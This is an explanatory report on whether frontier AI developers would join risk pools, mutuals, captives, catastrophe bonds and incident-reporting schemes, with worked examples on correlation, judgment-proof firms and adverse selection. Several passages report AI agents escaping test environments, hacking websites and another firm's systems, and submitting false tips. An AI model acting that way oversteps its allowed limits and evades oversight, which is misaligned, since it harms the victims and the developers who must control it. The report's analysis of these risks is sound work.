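# Voluntary participation in pooled insurance and incident-reporting schemes by AI developers

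## What risk pools and incident-reporting schemes are

In a risk pool, several firms pay into a common fund, or promise to, and any member that suffers a large loss draws on it. In an incident-reporting scheme, firms tell someone outside the company about accidents and near-accidents, so that others can avoid the same mistake or an authority can step in. Shipowners have pooled their losses for well over a century, and pilots and hospitals have their own reporting schemes. Lawyers, insurers and policy researchers now propose both for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

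Members of a risk pool contribute money, while members of an incident-reporting scheme contribute information, which is often more awkward to share. A firm might join one and avoid the other.

### How insurance spreads a loss

Suppose ten firms each have a 1 in 100 chance per year of an accident that costs $100 million. An uninsured firm pays nothing in most years, but $100 million in a year when it has an accident. An insurer offers each firm a policy for a premium of $0.7 million a year. The policy has a deductible of $10 million, which is the part of any loss the firm pays first, and a policy limit of $60 million, which is the most the insurer will pay. If an insured firm has an accident, it pays the first $10 million, the insurer pays the next $60 million, and the firm pays the remaining $30 million.

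Across ten firms, an accident happens about once in ten years. Over that time the insurer collects $70 million in premiums, pays out $60 million and keeps the rest for its costs and profit. Each firm pays a small regular premium instead of most of a rare, very large bill, and the premiums of the nine firms that had no accident in effect cover the payout to the tenth.

Even if premiums cover claims on average, the accident may come in the first year, when the insurer has collected $7 million and owes $60 million. Insurers prepare for this partly by holding capital and partly through reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. In return for a share of the premiums, another company might agree to pay whatever part of a claim exceeds $20 million. Accidents that happen together are harder to deal with. If all ten firms rely on the same faulty software, ten claims totalling $600 million can arrive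 in one week. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, raises this worry about AI in particular, because so many businesses depend on the models of a few providers.

The policies on sale for AI risks are small. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers one with a limit of up to $50 million, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The head of one AI insurer told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it. He has an interest in saying that demand is strong, but Anthropic, a likely buyer, has described the supply similarly. In its IPO filing, quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns investors that a catastrophic AI incident may be more than any single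 insurer, or possibly the whole industry, could cover.

Low limits matter most where a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it owns less than the damages a court could order it to pay. If an accident does $10 billion of harm and the firm behind it owns $4 billion, the victims go without the other $6 billion. The firm also has too little reason to guard against such an accident, since it can't lose more than it owns.

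Insurance can pay those victims, but it also creates moral hazard, the weakening of a firm's reason to take care once others bear its losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the size of this effect depends mainly on the policy limit, because the more the insurer will pay, the less the firm stands to lose. Insurers can counter moral hazard with deductibles, which leave part of every loss with the firm, and with premiums based on the firm's own record, which make carelessness expensive. They can also inspect the firm, require certain precautions, or refuse to cover it. Insurance scholars have long disputed whether these measures outweigh the moral hazard. Trout is not neutral in this dispute, since he works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup, but along with successes he does report failures, including insurers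 that underpriced their policies to win customers.

### Who owns the fund, and who pays

The ten firms above bought ordinary commercial policies. They could have covered the same accident in other ways, and the differences show up mostly after a disaster, when someone has to pay for the losses.

| Arrangement | Who owns it | Who pays for a large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial policy | The insurer's shareholders, or whoever else owns the insurer | The insurer and its reinsurers, up to the policy limit; the firm pays the rest |
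| Mutual | The firms that it insures | All the members, from the common fund and, if that runs short, through further payments |
| Captive | One firm | That firm, out of money it set aside in its own insurance company |
| Joint underwriting association | Usually nobody in the ordinary sense; a group of insurers runs it | The insurers in the group, which divide the losses by a formula |
| Government fund | The state | Taxpayers, or the industry through a levy |

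A mutual is closest to the everyday idea of a pool. If the ten firms owned their insurer, the $10 million left over after ten ordinary years would belong to them, minus running costs. In exchange, they would have to cover any shortfall. If the accident happened in the first year, with $7 million in the fund, $60 million to pay and no reinsurance, each firm would owe another $5.3 million. A payment like this, owed after a loss on top of what members have already paid, is called a retrospective premium.

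A captive is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. The firm pays it premiums but transfers very little risk, because any loss still falls on the same owner. This makes it a form of self-insurance, in which a firm covers losses from its own funds. According to the Financial Times report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, Microsoft, Meta and Google have all used captives for internet-era liabilities, but one large claim can empty a captive that holds too little and leave the parent exposed. OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive but said at the time that it did not have one. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion-dollar AI lawsuits* put the cover OpenAI had bought for emerging AI risks at about $300 million, a figure that another source disputed as too high.

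Insurers form a joint underwriting association, with regulators' approval or on their order, to cover a risk that the ordinary market refuses. The firms with the risk are customers of the association and do not own it. With a government fund, the state backs the losses. If it backs only losses above the level that private insurers can manage, the fund is called a backstop. Some industry officials have called for a backstop for AI liability in the United States, according to the Hindustan Times reprint.

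As of autumn 2026, no mutual or other risk pool owned by frontier developers appears to exist, though there are proposals for one. GovAI lists a developers' mutual among the instruments that catastrophic risks might require. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) describes a mutual that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and jointly fund safety research. Rune Kvist co-founded the company where Trout works. Trout thinks such a mutual is unlikely to form unless policymakers bring it about.

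### Telling others about incidents

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or a failure to secure it, caused harm or breached a set boundary. In 2026, for example, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) hacked into websites, and one submitted false tips about unsolved murders. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an engineer might find that an agent's monitoring was switched off for a week, then check the logs and see that the agent did nothing wrong. Other developers would probably still want to know how the monitoring came to be off.

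Incidents and near misses are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. An agent that leaves its test environment and then does nothing has breached a boundary, so the event counts as an incident under this report's definition, but a rule based only on harm would class it as a near miss. The wording matters a good deal once a law requires firms to report only one of the two.

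The fullest attempt to clarify the vocabulary for AI comes from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum runs a voluntary agreement among its members to share safety information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often treat as one.

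Information sharing, in the Forum's sense, is the continuous exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It goes in several directions and needs no triggering event. For example, a developer might warn the others about a new way to get past a model's safeguards before anyone has used it to do damage.

Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body that a qualifying incident has occurred. Each report responds to a specific event, has a deadline, and passes information one way, from the firm to the authority. A law or an order usually requires it, though the Forum says firms may also report voluntarily.

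Incident response means containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff lead it, often in a hurry, and outside investigators or government agencies join in serious cases. The Forum points out that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, so an agency can receive a good report and have nobody to act on it.

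Under this classification, near misses mostly count as information sharing. The Frontier Model Forum expects many of them to fall below the threshold for a formal report. It argues that voluntary channels suit them better, because a very broad duty to report would bury serious cases under trivial ones and might discourage firms from passing on early warnings. The argument is reasonable, but it is also what one would expect from companies that would have to write the reports, and it lets each firm decide which of its near misses to disclose. The Forum stated in slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

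In ordinary use "incident-reporting scheme" is broader than the Forum's definition, and covers any regular channel for telling outsiders about particular events. Pilots, for instance, can send confidential accounts of single events to a body that does not regulate them, which fits neither of the Forum's first two definitions very well. It helps to ask who receives the report:

- Rivals can check at once whether they have the same flaw, but they also learn where a competitor is weak, and competition law limits what rivals may discuss.
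- A trusted third party can remove names and pass on the lesson alone, provided that firms believe it will keep the names to itself.
- A regulator can order changes across the industry, and can also punish the firm that reported.
- The public, which includes customers, investors and people with claims for damages, can judge the firm and perhaps sue it.

A report made to one scheme can end up with another. The Frontier Model Forum warns against information-sharing arrangements that trigger a legal duty to report, because firms will be more guarded with their peers if they know that what they say will reach the regulator.

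### What members give and what they get back

A member of a risk pool pays some money before any loss and may pay more afterwards. It usually also provides some information, since an insurer wants to know what it is covering. Insurers of AI risks often test the system in simulations, which amounts to an informal audit. In return, the member can claim on the fund if it has an accident. It can also show its policy to nervous regulators and investors as evidence that an outsider has looked at the risk and accepted part of it, even if the policy covers far less than the possible loss.

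Members may also benefit if a pool helps prevent losses. In a post for LawAI, Trout gives the example of making a house fire-resistant. This protects the neighbours too, but the owner bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, so owners spend too little. An insurer that covers most of the street would save on many claims, and may find the work worth paying for. A pool of AI developers might pay for safety research for the same reason.

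A member of a reporting scheme reports what went wrong and receives other firms' reports in return. If reports go only to a regulator, the member may gain no more than the regulator's goodwill. Information differs from money in two ways that affect who joins. Every member can use the same information, whereas a dollar paid to one claimant can't go to another. Information is also easy to withhold, because people outside a company will rarely know which incidents it kept to itself, while a fund's managers can see by the end of the month who has not paid. This makes free-riding possible, meaning that a firm can take the benefits of a common effort without contributing to it.

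What a firm discloses can also affect its insurance. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover a company's directors because staff had reported a safety problem internally, according to the Hindustan Times reprint. Sacks meant this as a way to help enforce a voluntary industry agreement, but it might also lead a cautious company lawyer to advise staff to write less down.

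### Voluntary, induced and compulsory membership

A firm will join one of these schemes voluntarily only if it expects to be better off inside than with its best alternative outside. This is called the participation condition. If one of the ten firms had a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, it would get back an average of $60,000 a year for a premium of $700,000. It would stay out unless it badly wanted protection against a rare disaster, or the insurer recognised how safe it was and charged it less. When the price does not reflect each firm's risk, riskier firms tend to join and safer ones tend to stay out, which is called adverse selection.

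Membership is voluntary when the scheme's own benefits must be enough to meet the participation condition, as with the Forum's sharing agreement or an ordinary insurance policy. It is induced when somebody adds a separate legal or commercial benefit for those who join. For example, if pool members also received legal protection worth $1 million a year, the safe firm above would gain by paying its $700,000. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a bargain of this type for safety certification rather than insurance. Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Customers or investors can also induce membership by refusing to deal with uninsured firms. Induced members are formally free to leave,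 but they may lose so much by leaving that they have little real choice.

Membership is compulsory when a mandate legally requires developers to carry insurance, join a scheme or report incidents. Some mandates leave developers more choice than others. Trout favours one that would require frontier developers to hold cover for catastrophic risks and would rule out pure captives, while encouraging them to form a mutual or a specialised insurer. A proposal in Lawfare for "shared residual liability" would leave less choice, because it would put all frontier developers in a pool whether or not they had agreed to form one. They would be jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the firm at fault could pay, on the model of the American state associations through which insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor. According to a version of the same proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025),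 one advantage is that each firm would gain a financial stake in its rivals' safety and so a reason to share its safety tools with them.

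## What an AI developer gains by pooling its losses, and what it can do instead

For an insurance pool, the participation condition is a comparison of gains and costs. A firm joins if

V + S + R − P − L − D > A

V is the value to the firm of cover for its own losses. S is the value of services that come with the cover, such as safety inspections and help with claims, and R is what the firm gains because its cover reassures customers, investors and regulators. P is the premium, L is what the firm expects to pay towards other members' losses on top of the premium, and D is the cost of disclosure, which for a developer means letting outsiders, and perhaps rivals, see its safety records. A is the net gain from the firm's best alternative. If the alternative is simply to pay for its own accidents, A is zero.

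Suppose six developers each have a 1 in 100 chance per year of an accident that costs $10 billion, and each could afford to pay for it. Each loses $100 million a year on average. Splitting every loss equally doesn't change that average, because sharing accidents doesn't make them rarer. It changes only the size and frequency of the payments. A firm on its own pays $10 billion about once every 100 years, while a firm in the pool pays about $1.7 billion roughly once every 17 years.

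Most firms would prefer the pool's pattern, but a firm gains from joining only if that preference is worth more to it than the added costs. One way to measure the difference is the standard deviation, which describes how far the yearly bill tends to stray from its average. It is about $995 million for a firm on its own and about $406 million in the pool, provided the accidents are unrelated. If a firm would pay ten cents to remove each dollar of standard deviation, pooling is worth $59 million a year to it. If the pool's running costs are $15 million per member and opening its books costs the firm another $20 million, it gains $24 million a year and joins. In the terms of the condition, V is $159 million, P and L together are $115 million, D is $20 million, and S and R are assumed to be zero.

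All six firms here are equally risky, so adverse selection doesn't arise.

### Accidents that happen together

The $59 million depends on the accidents being unrelated. Let σ² be the variance of one firm's yearly loss (the square of its standard deviation), and let r be the correlation between any two firms' losses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. With n equal members, the variance of the total loss is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Each member pays 1/n of the total, so dividing by n² gives the variance of one member's share:

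σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding members shrinks the second term in the brackets but does not change the first, so a pool cannot reduce the variance below rσ², however many firms join. The table gives the standard deviation of a member's share as a percentage of what the firm would face alone.

| Correlation r | 6 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 71% |
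| 0.8 | 91% | 90% |

For accidents this rare, the correlation r is roughly the chance that a second firm has an accident in a year when the first one does. A correlation of 0.5 would arise if about half of each developer's risk came from a flaw that all six shared. When that flaw caused an accident, all six would owe $10 billion at once, so each firm's share of the total would equal its own full loss. Each firm would still face a $10 billion bill about once in 200 years, compared with once in 100 years on its own. Pooling would be worth only $24 million a year to each firm, $11 million less than the same $35 million of costs, so the firm would stay out.

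There are few frontier developers, so a pool of them would fall in the left-hand column. It is harder to tell whether it would fall near the top or the bottom. GovAI worries that many businesses depend on the same few providers. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) reports the same concern from the insurer Allianz Commercial, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports it from Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen.

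If a fault in one model harms 10,000 customers, those customers' insurers face 10,000 claims, but a pool of developers faces one member's loss. Even if that loss is huge, the other members can help pay for it. The pool would struggle to cover its losses only when different developers have them at the same time.

The leading developers all train large neural networks on very large datasets, so a weakness in the method might turn up in several companies' models. Someone who finds a way to misuse one model will probably try it on the others. The developers also share suppliers. Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*, a Turkish report that draws on CNBC.

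The law may be a more likely cause of simultaneous losses. Section 230, a 1996 US statute, largely shielded websites from liability for what their users posted. According to the Hindustan Times reprint, Moody's Analytics doubts that it also protects AI companies, since their models help create the content. A court ruling that it does not would expose every developer with a chatbot to liability on the same day. A ruling on the use of copyrighted books in training could do the same.

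Some accidents, however, seem to be one company's problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, treats this as a question for the two companies' insurers, and no other developer owed anything for it. A pool could spread the losses from such accidents quite well.

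Nobody seems to have estimated r for frontier developers, and the existing records of AI incidents aren't enough to do so. One project at MIT counted 179 incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025, but Eling cautions that growth in such databases partly reflects better reporting and wider use of AI. The databases also don't yet include a $10 billion accident, the kind a pool would exist to cover.

Even unrelated accidents could strain a pool of developers, because their wealth is correlated too. A disaster at one company would probably lower the others' share prices, so a mutual that then charged retrospective premiums would be charging its members when they were less able to pay. An insurer that also covers ships and houses has less of this problem. Trout estimates that American property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability, have around $1.1 trillion in spare capital, and very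 little of it depends on AI. A developers' mutual would want to buy reinsurance from companies like these, if they were willing to sell it.

### Services and reassurance

If a firm gains little from spreading its losses, membership has to offer enough other benefits to be worthwhile, and sometimes it does. Economists have long wondered why large companies with many separate businesses buy insurance at all. Part of the answer, which Trout adopts, is that they are paying for expertise in preventing losses and handling claims.

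It is less clear how much of this expertise a frontier developer would find useful. An insurer knows a great deal about lawsuits, but a developer's own staff know more about its models than the insurer does. The better argument for S is the safety research a pool might fund. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Unlike those insurers, the owners of a developers' mutual would be competing to sell the products the research covered.

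Insurance helps a developer sell its products by reassuring customers, though a fairly small policy may be enough. Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as practically required for selling to large businesses. Those customers want proof of ordinary cover, which a developer can provide without insuring against a catastrophe.

Investors have also been relaxed about the gap. Anthropic's prospectus included a warning that a catastrophe might be uninsurable, yet its initial public offering (IPO) reportedly drew orders for six times the available shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Investors may have thought the risk remote or not read the warning closely, but there is little sign that Anthropic would have raised more money by buying more insurance.

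### Losses bigger than the firm

The six developers above could all pay a $10 billion bill. A judgment-proof firm, meaning one that couldn't pay for all the damage it might cause, has less reason to insure. Suppose a firm has $10 billion in assets and a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The expected loss to society is $500 million a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $100 million, because it can't lose more than its $10 billion.

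An insurer that promises to pay the whole $50 billion has to charge at least $500 million a year to break even. That price is fair, but the coverage is worth only $100 million a year to the firm. The other $400 million would pay for compensation that victims would otherwise not receive, which doesn't benefit the firm.

Buying a smaller policy doesn't solve the problem. With a $20 billion policy, the victims would collect $20 billion from the insurer and then $10 billion from the firm, which would still be bankrupt. The firm keeps some of its assets only if the policy pays more than $40 billion. A $20 billion policy would save the firm after a $15 billion accident, but for the largest accidents, the firm gains nothing from any policy it could realistically buy.

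Trout thinks this model is too simple, because it counts only what a company owns today. A company with a promising future also stands to lose its later profits. If its investors would put in another $40 billion to keep it in business, they bear the whole $50 billion loss, and the $500 million premium no longer looks unreasonable. He also doubts that money at risk influences these companies' behaviour as much as the model assumes. He doesn't expect Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

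How far the problem applies to frontier developers depends on their finances, which have changed a great deal since Trout looked at them in 2025. He asked which developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion. He took that to be the most a single company can insure commercially, because the largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, run to a few billion dollars each and some companies hold several. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay, but most startups could not. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, and OpenAI, at $300 billion, could have paid only if investors stayed calm enough to give them more money.

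By the middle of 2026 Anthropic no longer needed its investors' confidence to pay a $20 billion liability. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the company held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June, so the liability would take about 15% of that. Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. In November Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), offering 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before costs.

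Anthropic could pay for even the $50 billion accident in the example, so the limited-liability argument doesn't apply to it in that case, but it would for a $300 billion accident. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers' potential liabilities run to tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars.

A developer that can easily pay $20 billion this year may not be able to in 2029, because it also needs cash for other commitments and its growth may slow. Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power and other infrastructure that could total $807 billion, by Muppidi and Hirsch's count. It can cancel some of them, including a deal with SpaceX that it can end on 90 days' notice from 2027, but others bind it for years. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers and the victims of any accident would all have claims on its assets. Its revenue grew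 by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after 144% in the second, and Understanding AI suggests that the company could struggle to meet its commitments if growth slows much further.

OpenAI is harder to judge because it has published no prospectus. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, but Altman then signalled that it would not go ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Your AI Reference (2026), a news-summary site and not a strong source, reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. If that is roughly right, OpenAI too could probably survive a $20 billion bill. A bill of that size would very likely have put Mistral and Cohere, two of the smaller companies on Trout's list, out of business. When he wrote, Mistral's yearly revenue was about $30 million and Cohere's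 about $100 million.

Demand for catastrophe cover is therefore weak among both the richest and the poorest developers. The richest can pay for most accidents themselves, while the poorest could pay so little after a catastrophe that the victims would bear most of the loss. Firms have the most reason to insure when their worst plausible accident would cost about as much as their own resources.

### Paying from the firm's own funds

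A developer that stays out of a pool will often insure itself, either by keeping cash in reserve or by setting up a captive, an insurer that it owns. Suppose a developer pays its captive $500 million a year and has a $10 billion accident at the end of the third year. The captive holds $1.5 billion plus interest, and the developer has to pay the rest. The captive has only spread part of the cost over time.

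Firms have reasons to use a captive anyway. It can issue a policy, which helps when a customer's contract requires proof of insurance. Because reinsurers mostly deal with insurers, a captive can also buy reinsurance directly and so pass on the part of the risk that outsiders are willing to take. If there is no accident, the money stays within the corporate group.

In the participation condition, a captive reduces L to zero and D to nearly zero, because the firm never pays for a rival's accident or shows a rival its safety records. The firm also gives up most of R. A policy from its own subsidiary doesn't prove that an outsider examined the risk and was willing to accept it, and a subsidiary is unlikely to threaten to cancel its parent's policy over poor safety. This is why Trout would bar pure captives if insurance became compulsory.

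Frontier developers have started moving towards self-insurance. In 2025 OpenAI was considering using some of its roughly $60 billion in investor funds to meet claims, The Decoder reported, citing the Financial Times. Its reported $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks equalled 0.5% of that sum. Anthropic used its own money to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus confirms insurance did not cover the full amount.

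The settlement would have been a serious expense for Anthropic in 2025, when its revenue was less than $5 billion. It comes to about 1% of the cash the company held in mid-2026, most of which came from investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic held the money for growth and earned more than $1 billion in interest on it in six months. While this cash lasts, self-insurance costs Anthropic almost nothing extra. After that, any money it sets aside for accidents will be money it can't spend on computing.

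### What insurers were selling in 2025 and 2026

Developers hold the usual corporate policies. Trout lists errors-and-omissions cover, for customers' claims that a faulty product cost them money; general liability cover, for injuries and property damage; and cyber cover. Brokers generally expected these policies to pay for most of the AI harms seen up to 2025, such as false statements by chatbots and some copyright claims.

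Existing policies are much less useful in a catastrophe. Trout is almost certain that they exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which include several of the disasters that people fear from advanced AI. Policies also limit the payout for any single error. If a company's policy has a limit of $5 million per claim and one mistake leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

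If an autonomous agent accidentally attacks another company, the agent's developer is less certain of an insurance payout than the victim is. Stewarts considers who would pay after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The victim's cyber policy would probably pay, since such policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is behind it. The developer's own cyber policy would not automatically cover its liability to the victim. Its errors-and-omissions policy might, but generally only if the victim alleges that the developer did something wrong, which may be hard to establish when an agent acted on its own.

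Most insurance cover for AI risks in 2026 was unintended. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover are "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes them. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so insurers can end up paying claims they never priced. They have therefore started to add exclusions. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and was considering more for AI agents. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law.

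A filing only gives an insurer permission to use the exclusion wording, so the high number of filings does not mean that insurers are rushing to use it. AIG and Chubb had the option but had not committed to using it, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Marsh earns money by placing cover, so it was defending its own business as well as its clients.

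RAND, an American think tank, found a mismatch in 2026 between businesses' rapid adoption of AI and the patchy market for insuring it, according to its report as quoted in the Hindustan Times reprint. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues for government measures to build up the market. Both are concerned chiefly with companies that use AI. A hospital that can't insure diagnostic software may decide not to buy it, which is a real problem, but developers such as OpenAI face a different one.

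New policies that explicitly cover AI are aimed mostly at users too. Cowbell, an American insurer, announced one for small and medium-sized businesses, to go on sale in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Some policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and some exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain. A frontier developer would struggle with either restriction, because it keeps releasing new models and can't fully explain any of them. Munich Re's $50 million limit is large for this market, but Anthropic took in that much revenue in less than seven hours, on average, in the third quarter of 2026.

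Insurers are holding back because of accidents that haven't happened, since past claims are too small to explain their caution. Allianz Commercial was tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, and thought they could cost the whole insurance industry around $100 million. AI would not yet rank among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers. Their caution is reasonable enough with a new technology, but it makes it very hard to agree on a price.

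In prospectus passages that the National Law Review quotes, Anthropic calls insurance for AI risks "nascent and evolving" and warns that it may be unable to get some cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". It doubts that its existing insurance would be enough if others misused its models or the models themselves misbehaved. Sellers also reports rising costs for directors' and officers' cover, and uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's losses without limit. These could leave Anthropic with large liabilities when it may be unable to insure itself fully.

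These warnings are only modest evidence of a shortage. Companies about to go public routinely publish long lists of risks, as Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A lawyer would want to include the warning about insurance even if cover were only slightly hard to find.

### Catastrophe bonds

Developers might also bypass insurers and sell the risk to investors. Insurers already do this for hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes the same for AI.

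The developer would set up a separate company to issue the bond. Investors pay in, say, $100 million at the start, and the company keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurs, some or all of the $100 million goes towards the losses. If none occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their money back. Because the money is set aside in advance, the developer doesn't depend on an insurer's ability to pay. It also owes nothing when a rival has an accident.

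The parties have to define the catastrophe in advance, and each way of doing so has a drawback. They could wait for a court to award damages, which is accurate but may take years. They could pick a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of more than a certain amount of resources. That would pay out quickly, but the event might do no harm, or the harm might come about in some other way. Or they could count AI losses across the whole industry, which avoids arguments about whose fault an accident was but gives each firm less reason to prevent its own accidents. AI Frontiers suggests a combination, in which the money would go into escrow after a measurable event and a court would later release it.

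The coupon would also depend on an independent index that scores each developer's safety precautions, and developers with better scores would pay less. Developers would have to publish technical data about their risks and submit to outside audits. A bond might therefore have a higher D than a mutual, whose members could keep the information among themselves.

AI Frontiers estimates that the coupon on a catastrophe bond would be between 10% and 14% of the cover each year. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year, and adds a margin of four to six times that because buyers of catastrophe bonds want much more than their expected loss, especially for risks that they find hard to model. Past catastrophe bonds have usually paid a smaller margin, about two to five times the expected loss.

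Part of the reason is that AI disasters, unlike hurricanes, might be closely tied to the stock market. An investor would probably lose money on the bond in the same week that technology shares fell. The commentary suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares, but that costs money, which they would presumably want back through a higher coupon.

The market would be small at first. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, their $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of total cover. Anthropic's copyright settlement was at least three times that. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, with help from regulation. AI Frontiers also argues that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed.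 But investors might equally refuse because the triggers were too hard to understand.

### Would developers buy more cover if they could?

The head of the AI insurer Testudo claims that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover. If he is right, insurers are not offering enough of it. OpenAI's small policy and Anthropic's warnings lend his claim some support.

A lack of capital probably doesn't fully explain why the policies on sale are small, since insurers provide billions in cover for airlines and nuclear operators. They are also eager to cover AI-related risks that are familiar, such as a fire at a data centre, and Aon calls data centres "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity". Insurers have no comparable history of losses for a frontier developer's liability. Eling recommends that they keep limits low and define their cover narrowly, so they seem to be keeping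 policies small deliberately, which is probably prudent.

But at the coupon that AI Frontiers estimates, $5 billion of cover would cost a developer $500 million to $700 million a year, for an expected payout of $100 million. The six developers in the earlier example would pay ten cents to remove each dollar of standard deviation. For this risk, that comes to about $70 million on top of the expected payout, while the investors would want an extra $400 million to $600 million. A developer would buy the cover only if it were willing to pay six to nine times as much as those six to remove the same risk. Anthropic, with $132 billion in the bank, could instead set aside $5 billion and earn interest on it.

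AI Frontiers, which argues for these bonds, assumes that a developer might spend about $10 million a year on them, enough to buy $70 million to $100 million of cover at the prices it gives. The claim that developers would buy billions of dollars of cover will remain untested until somebody offers a developer a large policy. The most likely reason this hasn't happened is a disagreement over price. Insurers and investors want a large margin because they can't measure the risk, and developers that can pay for most accidents themselves see no reason to accept that.

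A mutual would be one way around such a disagreement. Its members pay only for the accidents that happen, so if they are right that outsiders overestimate the risk, they would pay less than an outside insurer would charge. If six developers each promised up to $5 billion after a member's accident, the mutual could draw on $30 billion, more than Trout thinks any one company can insure commercially, and nobody would have to pay much before an accident. Five-sixths of that money would come from competitors of the firm that had the accident, so before signing, each developer would want to know how careful the other five were, and would have to let them find out the same about itself.

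## Adverse selection: which firms join when all pay the same

If a pool can't tell its careful developers from its careless ones, it has little choice but to charge them all the same price. If the careful ones then leave, the remaining firms are riskier on average, so the price rises and the next most careful firm has to reconsider whether to stay.

The term adverse selection comes from insurers. The economist George Akerlof borrowed it in 1970, when he gave the first formal account of the problem, and in 1976 Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how insurers might respond. The argument has four premises:

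1. Each firm knows its own risk better than the pool does.
2. The pool charges every member the same premium, which covers the members' average loss.
3. A firm leaves if the premium is more than the cover is worth to it, and cover is worth less to safer firms.
4. When safer firms leave, the pool has to raise the premium, and more firms may leave as a result.

In *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, Siegelman (2004) explains the theory and then argues that courts and academics have exaggerated the threat. The theory's logic is sound, but each of its premises can be false.

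### Four firms and one price

Suppose Firms 1, 2, 3 and 4 expect yearly losses of $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million, and each would pay up to 20% more than its own expected loss to be rid of the risk. The pool has no running costs and can't tell the firms apart, so it charges each of them the average, $25 million. Firm 1 would pay at most $12 million and Firm 2 at most $24 million, so both leave. The other two expect to lose $70 million between them, so the price rises to $35 million each. Firm 3 would pay up to $36 million and Firm 4 up to $48 million, so they stay.

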